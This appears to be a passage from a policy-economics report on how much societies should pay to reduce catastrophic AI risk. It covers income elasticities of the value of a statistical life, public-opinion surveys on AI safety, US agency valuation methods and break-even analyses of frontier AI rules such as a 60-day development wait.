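Safety research on AI might resemble that example, because it takes time as well as money. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a company during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The model takes its timing and risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and proposals on AI. In the model, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent if the company develops it at full speed. To keep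 the risk below about 1 percent a month, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. That takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety.

In this scenario, lack of time is a bigger obstacle than unwillingness to pay. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year, incomes would be about 50 percent higher after 18 months. At an elasticity of 1.5, the share of income people would pay for safety would rise by only about a fifth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people might also pay more in advance because they expect to be rich. But at θ = 2 that would add little, since even a tenfold rise in consumption makes a future year of life only about 15 percent better.

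Risk also falls slowly in the Kuznets curve. With the numbers in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the yearly risk eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. At 10 percent growth, halving it would still take about 35 years. In the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asks why the graphs cover hundreds of years when people usually discuss the danger from AI over 20 to 100 years.

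Gan's alternative is for the company to do the safety research first and then develop the stronger systems. Because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years. But the plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. The delay can't exceed about a year without letting a rival catch up, so if the research turned out to be much less productive than assumed, the company couldn't keep the danger down in time.

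Competition between countries also weakens the argument from growth. One commenter in the same discussion replies that countries, however rich, will spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear defeat. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model leaves this out because it has one government choosing for everybody. They answer that slowing technology reduces the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the safety that growth would bring. For AI, a failure lasting a few years might be long enough.

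According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from how much people consume, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. The later model meets much of this objection by letting technology raise the danger directly, but it still assumes that a society can make itself safe by giving up enough consumption. Aschenbrenner had already warned that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and further research yields less and less.

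## What surveys show about demand for AI safety at different incomes

Nearly all the elasticities so far come from workers' pay or from surveys about accidents and disease. If they carry over to AI, richer people should be more willing than poorer people to accept slower growth in exchange for safety when the elasticity is above one, and less willing when it is below one. Several recent surveys ask people to make a similar choice.

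### Seven countries compared

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, about 2,000 in each of seven countries. They recruited people through a survey company's online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each about the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure how much each feature affects the chance that people choose a proposal, separately from the other features.

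A safety aim raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. This somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time.

| Country | World Bank income group | Points that a safety aim adds | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) |
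|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High | 22 | 5.54 |
| Germany | High | 21 | 5.30 |
| United States | High | 17 | 5.40 |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | 14 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | 9 | 5.28 |
| India | Lower-middle | 3 | 4.77 |
| China | Upper-middle | 1 | 5.59 |

The preference for safety averages 20 points in the three high-income countries, 8 in the three upper-middle-income ones and 3 in India, the pattern an elasticity above one would produce. But within the groups the order is reversed. Among the upper-middle-income countries, the preference falls as output per head rises, from 14 points in South Africa to 9 in Brazil and 1 in China. Among the high-income countries, it is weakest in the United States, the richest. Support for regulating AI in general follows income even less closely, since it is highest in China.

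The figures for India and China are also uncertain. Both fall just short of statistical significance when weighted to correct for having too few less-educated respondents, but reach it without the weights. In India, only 47 percent of respondents passed an attention check. Careless answers push the result towards an even split, so the true preference there may be stronger. Inattention explains China's result less well, since 69 percent passed there.

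The experiment also provides little evidence about catastrophe, because its introductions mentioned dangers such as lost jobs, biased policing and arms races, but no event that could kill a large share of people.

### Other reasons why countries differ

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. People in North America and Europe tended to be less excited about AI and more nervous than people elsewhere, which again suggests that worry rises with output per head. Singapore is an exception, because it is about as rich as the United States, yet people there are more excited than nervous. In India the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 points in one year, far too quickly for income to be the cause.

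Another Ipsos survey, run with Google, gives almost the opposite ranking of countries. Respondents said whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Overall, 58 percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose regulation. Support for regulation was highest in India, at 54 percent. It was only 37 percent in Germany, although Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The wording probably explains much of the difference. People who want protection from dangerous AI may not want to protect industries from competition, especially if the alternative is better medicine.

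People in countries with different incomes also expect different benefits from AI. In China, 78 percent of people expected AI to save them time, against 56 percent worldwide. Only 33 percent of Americans thought it would improve their jobs, against 40 percent worldwide. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth from technology because their countries are at an earlier stage of development. Under Jones's rule for when to stop using AI, higher expected growth justifies taking more risk. A weak preference for safety in a poorer country could therefore reflect optimism about AI rather than a low value placed on safety.

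Trust in government is another possible explanation, since people who trust their government to control a technology have less reason to be nervous about it. According to Stanford HAI, 81 percent of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 percent in the United States, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. But the results vary between surveys. When the Pew Research Center asked about regulating AI effectively, 44 percent of Americans said they trusted their government to do it. Among individuals, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI.

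Exposure to AI might matter too, but the evidence on who is most exposed conflicts. In a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, more than 80 percent of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. The survey was online, though, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Data on whole populations show more AI use in countries with higher GDP per head.

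The hardest problem in measuring the elasticity is that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. The elasticity describes how willingness to pay for a given cut in risk changes with income, but a person who favours safety in a poll may just believe that the risk is large. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety among people who saw AI as risky, thought its effects unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. People in China were more optimistic than those in the other six countries.

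### Richer and poorer people in the same country

Comparing people within one country removes the differences between governments and economies. Lundgren and Tallberg held country, age, education, occupation and several attitudes fixed. They found that support for regulating AI was 0.39 points higher on the seven-point scale among middle-income people than among low-income people, and 0.62 points higher among high-income people. This 0.62-point gap is about as large as the gap in support between people who see AI as mainly a risk and those who see it as mainly an opportunity.

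However, better-off people seemed to care less about safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. Taken at face value, this resembles research on the VSL, where comparisons within a country also tend to give lower elasticities than those between countries.

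Much of the gap may come from where the elite respondents live. Each country had its own income bands, and 48 percent of respondents in India and 35 percent in China fell into the high-income band, compared with only about 13 percent in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg do not mention adjusting the comparison for country. Even if income had no effect on preferences within any country, high-income respondents would have an average preference for safety of about 9 points, against almost 15 for low-income respondents, because so many high-income respondents live in India and China. That difference is about two-thirds of the 8.5-point gap between the elite group and the rest. This estimate is rough because the elite group also depends on education and occupation, but the true gap within countries is probably much smaller than 8.5 points.

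The best American figures by income come from the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which in 2025 asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough.

| Income | Not far enough | Too far | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 35% | 29% | 37% |
| $30,000 to $69,999 | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| $70,000 to $99,999 | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| $100,000 or more | 44% | 29% | 26% |

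Concern about too little regulation rises at an income of $30,000, partly because the poorest people were more often unsure, and then stays level. Among people who gave an opinion, 55 percent in the lowest income band expected too little regulation, compared with 63 and 65 percent in the middle two bands and 60 percent in the highest. Support for stricter rules therefore hardly changes across the incomes most Americans have.

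*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78 percent answered six or more, and 48 percent answered ten.

They then asked whom people would trust to manage such systems. Compared with people on less than $25,000, those on $100,000 or more had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing a partnership between countries over "none of the above", and 2.9 times the odds of choosing a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. Income had no significant effect on whether people thought oversight unnecessary. In both American surveys, then, richer people were more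 likely to have an opinion, but there is little sign that they wanted more safety.

### American polls that mention a cost

Most Americans say they want more protection from AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such questions are easy to agree with because they don't mention anything people would have to give up. Most people in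 the October poll also thought growing the economy was highly important.

Some pollsters do mention a tradeoff. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American leadership in technology. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

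In a 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026). Swartz's summary gives no percentages for this choice. A majority in the company's 2025 survey wanted to keep the lead, so voters who chose stricter rules were risking something that people cared about.

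The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed set of choices. The institute, which studies and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It asked them to choose between two policies at a time for the most advanced systems, and usually included the strongest objection to each.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
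| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved the more powerful systems safe. Many more people chose it when the alternative was no regulation than when the alternative was safety standards. Similarly, 57 percent supported banning local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. Support for a measure therefore depends heavily on the alternative, and a single approval figure does not measure how much people want it.

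Sponsors can also influence a poll through their choice of questions. The Gallup survey and the institute's survey had sponsors with different concerns but found similar support for safety rules, at 80 and 78 percent, so it is less likely that either sponsor's wording created the majority. However, both surveys used the word "safety" for one option and described the other as having fewer rules or none, so a third sponsor's wording would be a useful check.

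These polls add little about income, because the AI Policy Institute breaks its results down only by party, age and gender. Age made the largest difference: 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. Incomes also vary with age, so a simple comparison of rich and poor voters would partly reflect the difference between old and young.

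### Why approval is not willingness to pay

Estimating a VSL requires a price and a reduction in risk, and the polls give neither. Gallup's respondents who accepted that AI would develop "more slowly" could have had in mind a delay of a month or of twenty years. Someone with an income of $85,000 could have given the same answer whether they expected slower growth to cost them 1 percent of their income ($850 a year) or 20 percent ($17,000 a year).

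The benefit is just as vague. At a VSL of $10 million, a rule could be worth $1,000 or $100,000 to a person, depending on whether it lowers their risk of death by 0.01 or 1 percentage points. Respondents might also have been thinking about stolen data rather than death. As in the Pew survey on asteroid defence, nobody had to pay for the priority they chose.

For the same reason, we can't estimate the income elasticity from these polls. If a poor person would pay up to $100 a year for a safety rule and a rich person up to $3,000, both would say yes to a pollster who asked whether they support the rule without naming a price. The flat support above $30,000 in the American figures is therefore compatible with an elasticity of 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

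Researchers do not seem to have asked the public whether they would give up a sum of money, or a stated amount of economic growth, for a stated cut in the risk from AI, though such a survey may exist. They have asked such questions about other shared dangers, such as gun violence. Economists' figures for AI, such as those from Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)*, come from calculations rather than surveys.

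### A survey that could measure it

Respondents could first estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The researchers would then ask them all to assume the same figure, say 10 in 1,000, and would describe a programme that lowers it to 9 in 1,000. This would separate what people believe about the danger from what they would pay to reduce it. A grid of 1,000 dots could show both risks.

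Each respondent would vote for or against the programme at a randomly chosen yearly tax, which everyone in the country would pay either in proportion to income or as an equal sum. At a VSL of $10 million, the programme is worth $10,000 to each person, or $1,000 a year for ten years, so the yearly tax might range from $50 to $5,000. Rich and poor respondents should see the same range, because different opening prices may have distorted the Chengdu surveys. Some respondents would see a programme that removed half as much risk, to check that answers depend on the amount of risk removed.

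A second version would ask people to give up some income growth. They might choose between incomes 50 percent higher in ten years with a 1 percent risk of extinction, and incomes 40 percent higher with a 0.9 percent risk. Many people may find this choice more natural than a tax, and it is closer to the real cost of slowing AI. It would also show whether people mind missing out on future income less than having money taken from them.

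The income elasticity should be easier to estimate than the VSL itself. Suppose people with an income of $30,000 would pay $300 a year. People with $150,000 would pay about $670 if the elasticity is 0.5, $1,500 if it is 1 and $3,350 if it is 1.5. A survey of a few thousand people would have a good chance of telling these cases apart, provided it included plenty of rich respondents. Researchers could also ask the same people about an ordinary risk, such as road accidents. If richer people paid proportionally more for protection from accidents but not from AI, the published elasticities would be wrong for AI policy.

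The answers would still be hypothetical, and nobody has experience of paying to prevent extinction. Some people would refuse any price on principle, while others would agree to a tax they would vote against in a real election. As in other surveys, these errors would distort the elasticity only if they varied with income.

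## What the estimates mean for cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI rules

Until a survey measures what people would pay for a lower risk from AI, a regulator weighing a rule on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) has to use the VSL that governments already apply to cars, medicines and air pollution. The regulator multiplies the VSL by the expected number of deaths prevented and compares the result with the cost of the rule. The income elasticity matters when the deaths would occur years from now, because the VSL will depend on how much richer people are by then.

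### The values American agencies use

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) sets the VSL at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million in 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. DOT raises the figure each year for inflation and growth in real incomes. In 2013, it raised the income elasticity it uses from 0.55 to 1.0 in its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, and it has kept that method since.

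The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same central VSL, $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS also uses an elasticity of 1.0. It expects real earnings to grow by 1.117 percent a year, so its VSL reaches $15.6 million in 2035.

EPA uses a lower VSL and adjusts it less for income. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) puts the VSL at $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30 million, and EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated preferences. To adjust for income growth, EPA uses elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0, and some of its analyses draw at random from a triangular distribution over the three,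 with a mean of about 0.5.

These adjustments differ little over a decade of ordinary growth but greatly after the tenfold rise in income that some AI forecasts include. No agency designed its formula for a rise that large.

| Agency | VSL | Income elasticity | VSL after a tenfold rise in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | $14.2 million | 1.0 | $142 million |
| HHS | $14.1 million | 1.0 | $141 million |
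| EPA | $10.7 million | 0.40 (0.08 to 1.0) | $27 million ($13 million to $107 million) |

EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people see it, including whether it is ordinary or catastrophic, and finds too little evidence to adjust the VSL for nearly all of them. A regulator who followed EPA's method would value a death in an AI catastrophe the same as a death from any other cause.

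Britain indirectly uses an elasticity close to 1. For many years the Treasury's *Green Book*, its handbook for appraising public spending, has set a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year for most costs and benefits but 1.5 percent for risks to life and health. The lower rate leaves out the 2 points for expected growth in consumption, which has the same effect as raising the VSL by 2 percent a year as people get richer. The British VSL itself is far lower than the American one, at roughly £2 million, and is based on old surveys about road accidents. Income per head in Britain is around 60 percent of the American figure, so income alone could explain the gap only if the elasticity were above 3. Most of the gap must come from how the two governments measured the VSL.

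### Federal guidance since 2025

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse their rules, mainly through Circular A-4. A 2023 revision lowered the discount rate to 2 percent. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked that revision and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that tracks changes to government environmental data. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) did the same for a companion circular, restoring its 1992 version.

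The 2003 circular requires agencies to estimate costs and benefits at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, but it lets them choose the VSL. It notes that studies have found values from $1 million to $10 million and recommends none in particular, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

For a rule that prevents deaths far in the future, the change in the discount rate matters more than the dispute over elasticity. On HHS's assumptions, the VSL in 30 years will be about $19.7 million. Preventing a death in 30 years is therefore worth $10.9 million today at a 2 percent discount rate, $8.1 million at 3 percent and $2.6 million at 7 percent. At 3 percent, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 increases today's value only from $6.9 million to $9.6 million.

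Executive Order 14192 also set up a separate tally of what rules cost. OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, explains in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* that agencies compare the costs of new rules with the savings from repealing old ones, discounting both at 7 percent as if they lasted forever. A rule costing $200 million a year counts as $2.9 billion. A frontier AI rule costing $10 billion a year would count as about $143 billion, and the tally would not include the lives it saved.

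EPA went further in January 2026, when it weakened limits on pollution from gas turbines and, in the same rule, stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the change covers every proposal from EPA's air office. EPA said its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), EPA will keep counting tons of pollution while it considers other techniques. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not pricing a health effect does not mean ignoring it.

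Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), economists at the think tank Resources for the Future, reject this reasoning in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. One of them used to run EPA's work on the benefits of clean air. They point out that EPA has published confidence ranges for its benefit estimates for decades and that panels of outside scientists have repeatedly approved its methods. Costs are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis covers that uncertainty in six lines and still reports the costs in dollars. This last point is hard to answer, because uncertainty would be as much a reason to remove the costs as the benefits.

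EPA's decision matters for AI because decades of epidemiology link fine particles to death, whereas estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend on judgement. An agency that applied EPA's new standard to a frontier AI rule would give the cost in dollars but describe the benefit only in words. The retreat is not government-wide, though, as HHS and DOT both issued updated VSLs in March 2026.

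### What lawmakers counted in the AI laws

Legislators passed the main laws on frontier AI without an official estimate of the monetary value of avoiding a catastrophe. When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it considered an average "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, worth €170,000. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission described benefits such as safer products and better protection of people's rights, but did not give them a monetary value. Its figures are also of little use for frontier AI, because lawmakers added the duties for the most capable general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed.

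California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, apply to the largest AI developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that laws of this kind require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and argues that such transparency is no longer enough. State legislatures do not normally carry out the cost-benefit analysis that federal agencies do. In California, the staff of the appropriations committees estimate what a bill will cost state agencies and courts. In New York, the sponsor's memo covers the effect on state and local budgets. Neither procedure calls for an estimate of what the companies will spend or what a lower risk is worth to the public.

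A rough calculation suggests that both laws would easily pass a cost-benefit test. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. At a VSL of $10 million, preventing 50 deaths is worth $500 million. If the law cost companies $100 million a year in total, which is a guess and probably a high one, it would pay for itself by preventing one such incident every five years.

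### Break-even calculations

When an agency cannot estimate a benefit, the 2003 circular recommends asking how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile. For AI rules, this means finding the break-even risk reduction, which is the cut in the probability of catastrophe at which the benefits equal the costs.

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and protects 340 million people, each with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. The rule costs each person about $29 a year and breaks even if it prevents $10 billion ÷ $10 million, or 1,000, expected deaths a year. To do that by reducing the risk of everyone in the country dying, it would have to cut that yearly risk by 1,000 ÷ 340 million, or about 1 in 340,000.

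| Yearly cost of the rule | Cost per person | Break-even cut in the yearly risk | As a share of a 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.29 | 1 in 34 million | 0.003% |
| $1 billion | $2.94 | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | $29 | 1 in 340,000 | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | $294 | 1 in 34,000 | 3% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $912 | 1 in 11,000 | 9% |

The last column assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, the figure Jones uses, spread evenly across the years. If the risk is instead about 0.05 percent a decade, as the expert forecasters estimate, the $10 billion rule would have to remove 6 percent of it. Using DOT's VSL lowers the required cut in probability to about 1 in 480,000. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the population, the required cut would be ten times as large.

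### The cost of a 60-day wait

Few proposed rules for frontier AI have a yearly cost. Many would instead slow development, and their main cost would be delayed economic growth. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one such law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law's five principles include outside audits and speed limits to stop AI systems from improving their successors in a runaway loop. Under the speed limit, a company that had just trained a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, says the wait could become much longer later. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version.

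A 60-day wait before each new AI model would delay progress by more than 60 days in total, but by less than 60 days per model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Superintelligence arrived 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delay per model is shorter than the wait because researchers in the forecast keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind.

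The cost of a 126-day delay depends on how much AI raises growth, which has to be assumed. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year until the advanced systems arrive and faster afterwards, a delay makes income slightly lower at every later date. Suppose the analysis counts 30 years of these losses and discounts them at the new growth rate, so that each year's loss is worth the same share of today's GDP.

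| Growth once AI arrives | Income lost in each later year | Value over 30 years | Break-even cut in the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 percentage points |
| 5% | 1.0% | $9.3 trillion | 0.27 percentage points |
| 10% | 2.6% | $24 trillion | 0.70 percentage points |

In the middle case, the 60-day wait is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk of everyone dying from, say, 1 percent to 0.73 percent, which is a large reduction for a two-month delay. If the total risk is 10 percent, the wait breaks even by removing less than a thirtieth of it, which is much more plausible. The 14-day wait breaks even in the middle case if it lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points. A 90-day wait would cost up to 50 percent more than a 60-day one.

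Even some strong advocates of slowing AI down doubt that a delay would achieve much. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. On the assumptions of the middle case, a five-year delay would have to cut the total risk by 3.7 percentage points to be worth its cost. No delay could do that if the total risk is only 1 percent, but someone who puts the risk at 25 percent might think the delay well worth it. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait therefore comes from disagreement about the size of the risk.

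The elasticity matters less here because the danger would come within a few years. At 2 percent growth, VSLs projected five years ahead with elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5 differ by about a tenth. The elasticity matters more indirectly, through the discount rate. Discounting at the growth rate is right for people whose θ is 1. People with a θ of 2 would care less about extra income in an already rich future, so a smaller cut in risk would persuade them to wait.

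### Rules that last for decades

The elasticity counts for more when a rule stays in force for a long time. If income grows at a rate g and the discount rate is r, a benefit worth B at today's VSL has this present value when it arrives in year t:

B × (1 + g)^(ηt) / (1 + r)^t

The value of the benefit grows by roughly η × g a year, and discounting reduces it by r a year. Suppose a rule prevents 1,000 expected deaths in each of the next 30 years, worth $10 billion a year at today's VSL. The table gives the total in today's money.

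| Income growth | Discount rate | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | $224 billion | $259 billion | $301 billion |
| 2% | 7% | $138 billion | $155 billion | $176 billion |
| 10% | 3% | $402 billion | $973 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| 10% | 7% | $223 billion | $474 billion | $1.2 trillion |

A rule that costs a flat $10 billion a year has a present-value cost of $196 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $124 billion at 7 percent. Its benefits exceed its cost in every cell of the table, so a regulator does not need to decide which income elasticity is correct.

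If the cost instead grows with the economy, a rule that breaks even today also breaks even in present value at η = 1, passes at 1.5 and fails at 0.5. At 2 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, two regulators who used elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5 would disagree only about rules whose benefits today are between 86 and 115 percent of their costs. Few estimates in this field are precise enough to show that a rule falls inside that band. The top of HHS's range for the VSL, for example, is more than three times the bottom. At 10 percent growth the band widens to between 36 and 242 percent, and the elasticity could determine whether many rules pass.

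A 3 percent discount rate does not sit well with 10 percent growth, though. Economists usually set the rate for public projects as a sum:

r = impatience + θ × g

The elasticity of the VSL also rises with θ, since η = θ + 1/v in Hall and Jones's model. A regulator who uses a high elasticity because θ is high should therefore also use a high discount rate. The value of future lives grows at ηg and is discounted at r. The θ terms cancel, so the present value grows at g/v minus impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later. With 10 percent growth, v at 6 and impatience at 1 percent, that is about 0.7 percent a year whatever the elasticity.

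The elasticity still affects the decision, but now through the costs. When θ is high, income given up by rich people in the future counts for little today. If a rule breaks even today and its cost grows with the economy, then over 30 years, with v held at 6, its benefits are about 0.4 times its costs at an elasticity of 0.5 and about twice its costs at 1.5. An agency that raises its VSL with income at an elasticity of 1.5 but discounts at a fixed 3 percent gets a much larger benefit, because it accounts for growth in the VSL but not in the discount rate.

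### Whose VSL to use

Governments mostly apply a single VSL to rich and poor people within a country, as EPA does. Agencies also avoid other distinctions, such as age. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult rate but returned to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

Between countries, by contrast, analysts adjust the VSL for income. The OECD's adjusted values, for example, are $8.5 million for the United States and about $240,000 for Tanzania. Many people find this offensive because it seems to imply that an American is worth 35 Tanzanians. Economists answer that the VSL measures only how much of their own money people would give up to reduce their risk of death. Suppose an agreement on AI cost each Tanzanian $20 a year and lowered everyone's yearly risk by 1 in 100,000.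 That reduction is worth $2.40 at the Tanzanian value and $85 at the American value. A planner who used the American value for everyone would approve the agreement and take $20 from Tanzanians who would rather spend it on food.

Scaling down the benefit of a rule to reflect what people can afford is sound when the people who benefit also pay. But when a rich country pays for protection that also covers Tanzania, it isn't taking Tanzanians' money, so it has no reason to count the benefit to them as smaller because they could have afforded less.

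Extinction also differs from most cases in which this objection arises. A government choosing where to build a hospital can favour rich lives over poor ones, but protection from extinction covers everyone. Valuing rich and poor lives differently therefore changes the total benefit a regulator weighs against the cost, and who ought to pay that cost, but it cannot change who survives.

| Whose lives the regulator counts | VSL | Total value | Break-even cut for a $10 billion rule |
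|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | $10 million | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 340,000 |
| Everyone, at the OECD's world average | $2.7 million | $22 quadrillion | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Everyone, at the American value | $10 million | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 8 million |

Including people in other countries raises the benefit more than sixfold, and using the American value for them raises it further, by a factor of less than four. The 2003 circular tells agencies to concentrate on effects within the United States, so an American analysis would normally use only the first row.

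Analysts can use people's own values without favouring the rich by weighting each dollar by how much it matters to the person who gains or loses it. The 2023 circular permitted this, with a θ of 1.4, before it was withdrawn. If the weight falls with income at the rate θ while the VSL rises at the rate η, the weighted value of a life depends on income only through the difference, 1/v, which is small, so poor and rich lives count almost equally. The same weights apply to costs, so a rule that charged poor people would look much worse than one that charged rich people the same amount.

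### Objections to the calculations

A regulator using a break-even figure doesn't have to state the probability of a catastrophe, but still has to decide whether a rule could plausibly cut the yearly risk by 1 in 340,000. No one can distinguish a cut that small from zero, so anyone who wants a rule can assert that it achieves at least that much, and a dozen rules could pass on assertion alone. The test should therefore require a reason to expect the effect, such as a specific failure that an audit would catch. It should also count increases in risk. If a rule drove some development to a less careful company or country, and so raised the yearly risk by 1 in 340,000, that alone would cost $10 billion a year.

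Besides its financial cost, delay leads to deaths that AI medicine would have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and still wants to slow its development. If AI medicine would prevent a tenth of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year, a 126-day delay would lead to about 100,000 deaths and would have to cut the total risk by another 0.03 percentage points to offset them. That is a ninth of the break-even figure in the middle case, so it doesn't overturn the result. These deaths would matter more if a delay held back medicine without improving safety.

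Patel proposes an amendment that might lower this cost. A company would have to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Customers would get the benefits during the wait, and their use would expose faults that the company had missed. But they would be using a model that had been examined for less time than Amodei's plan intends.

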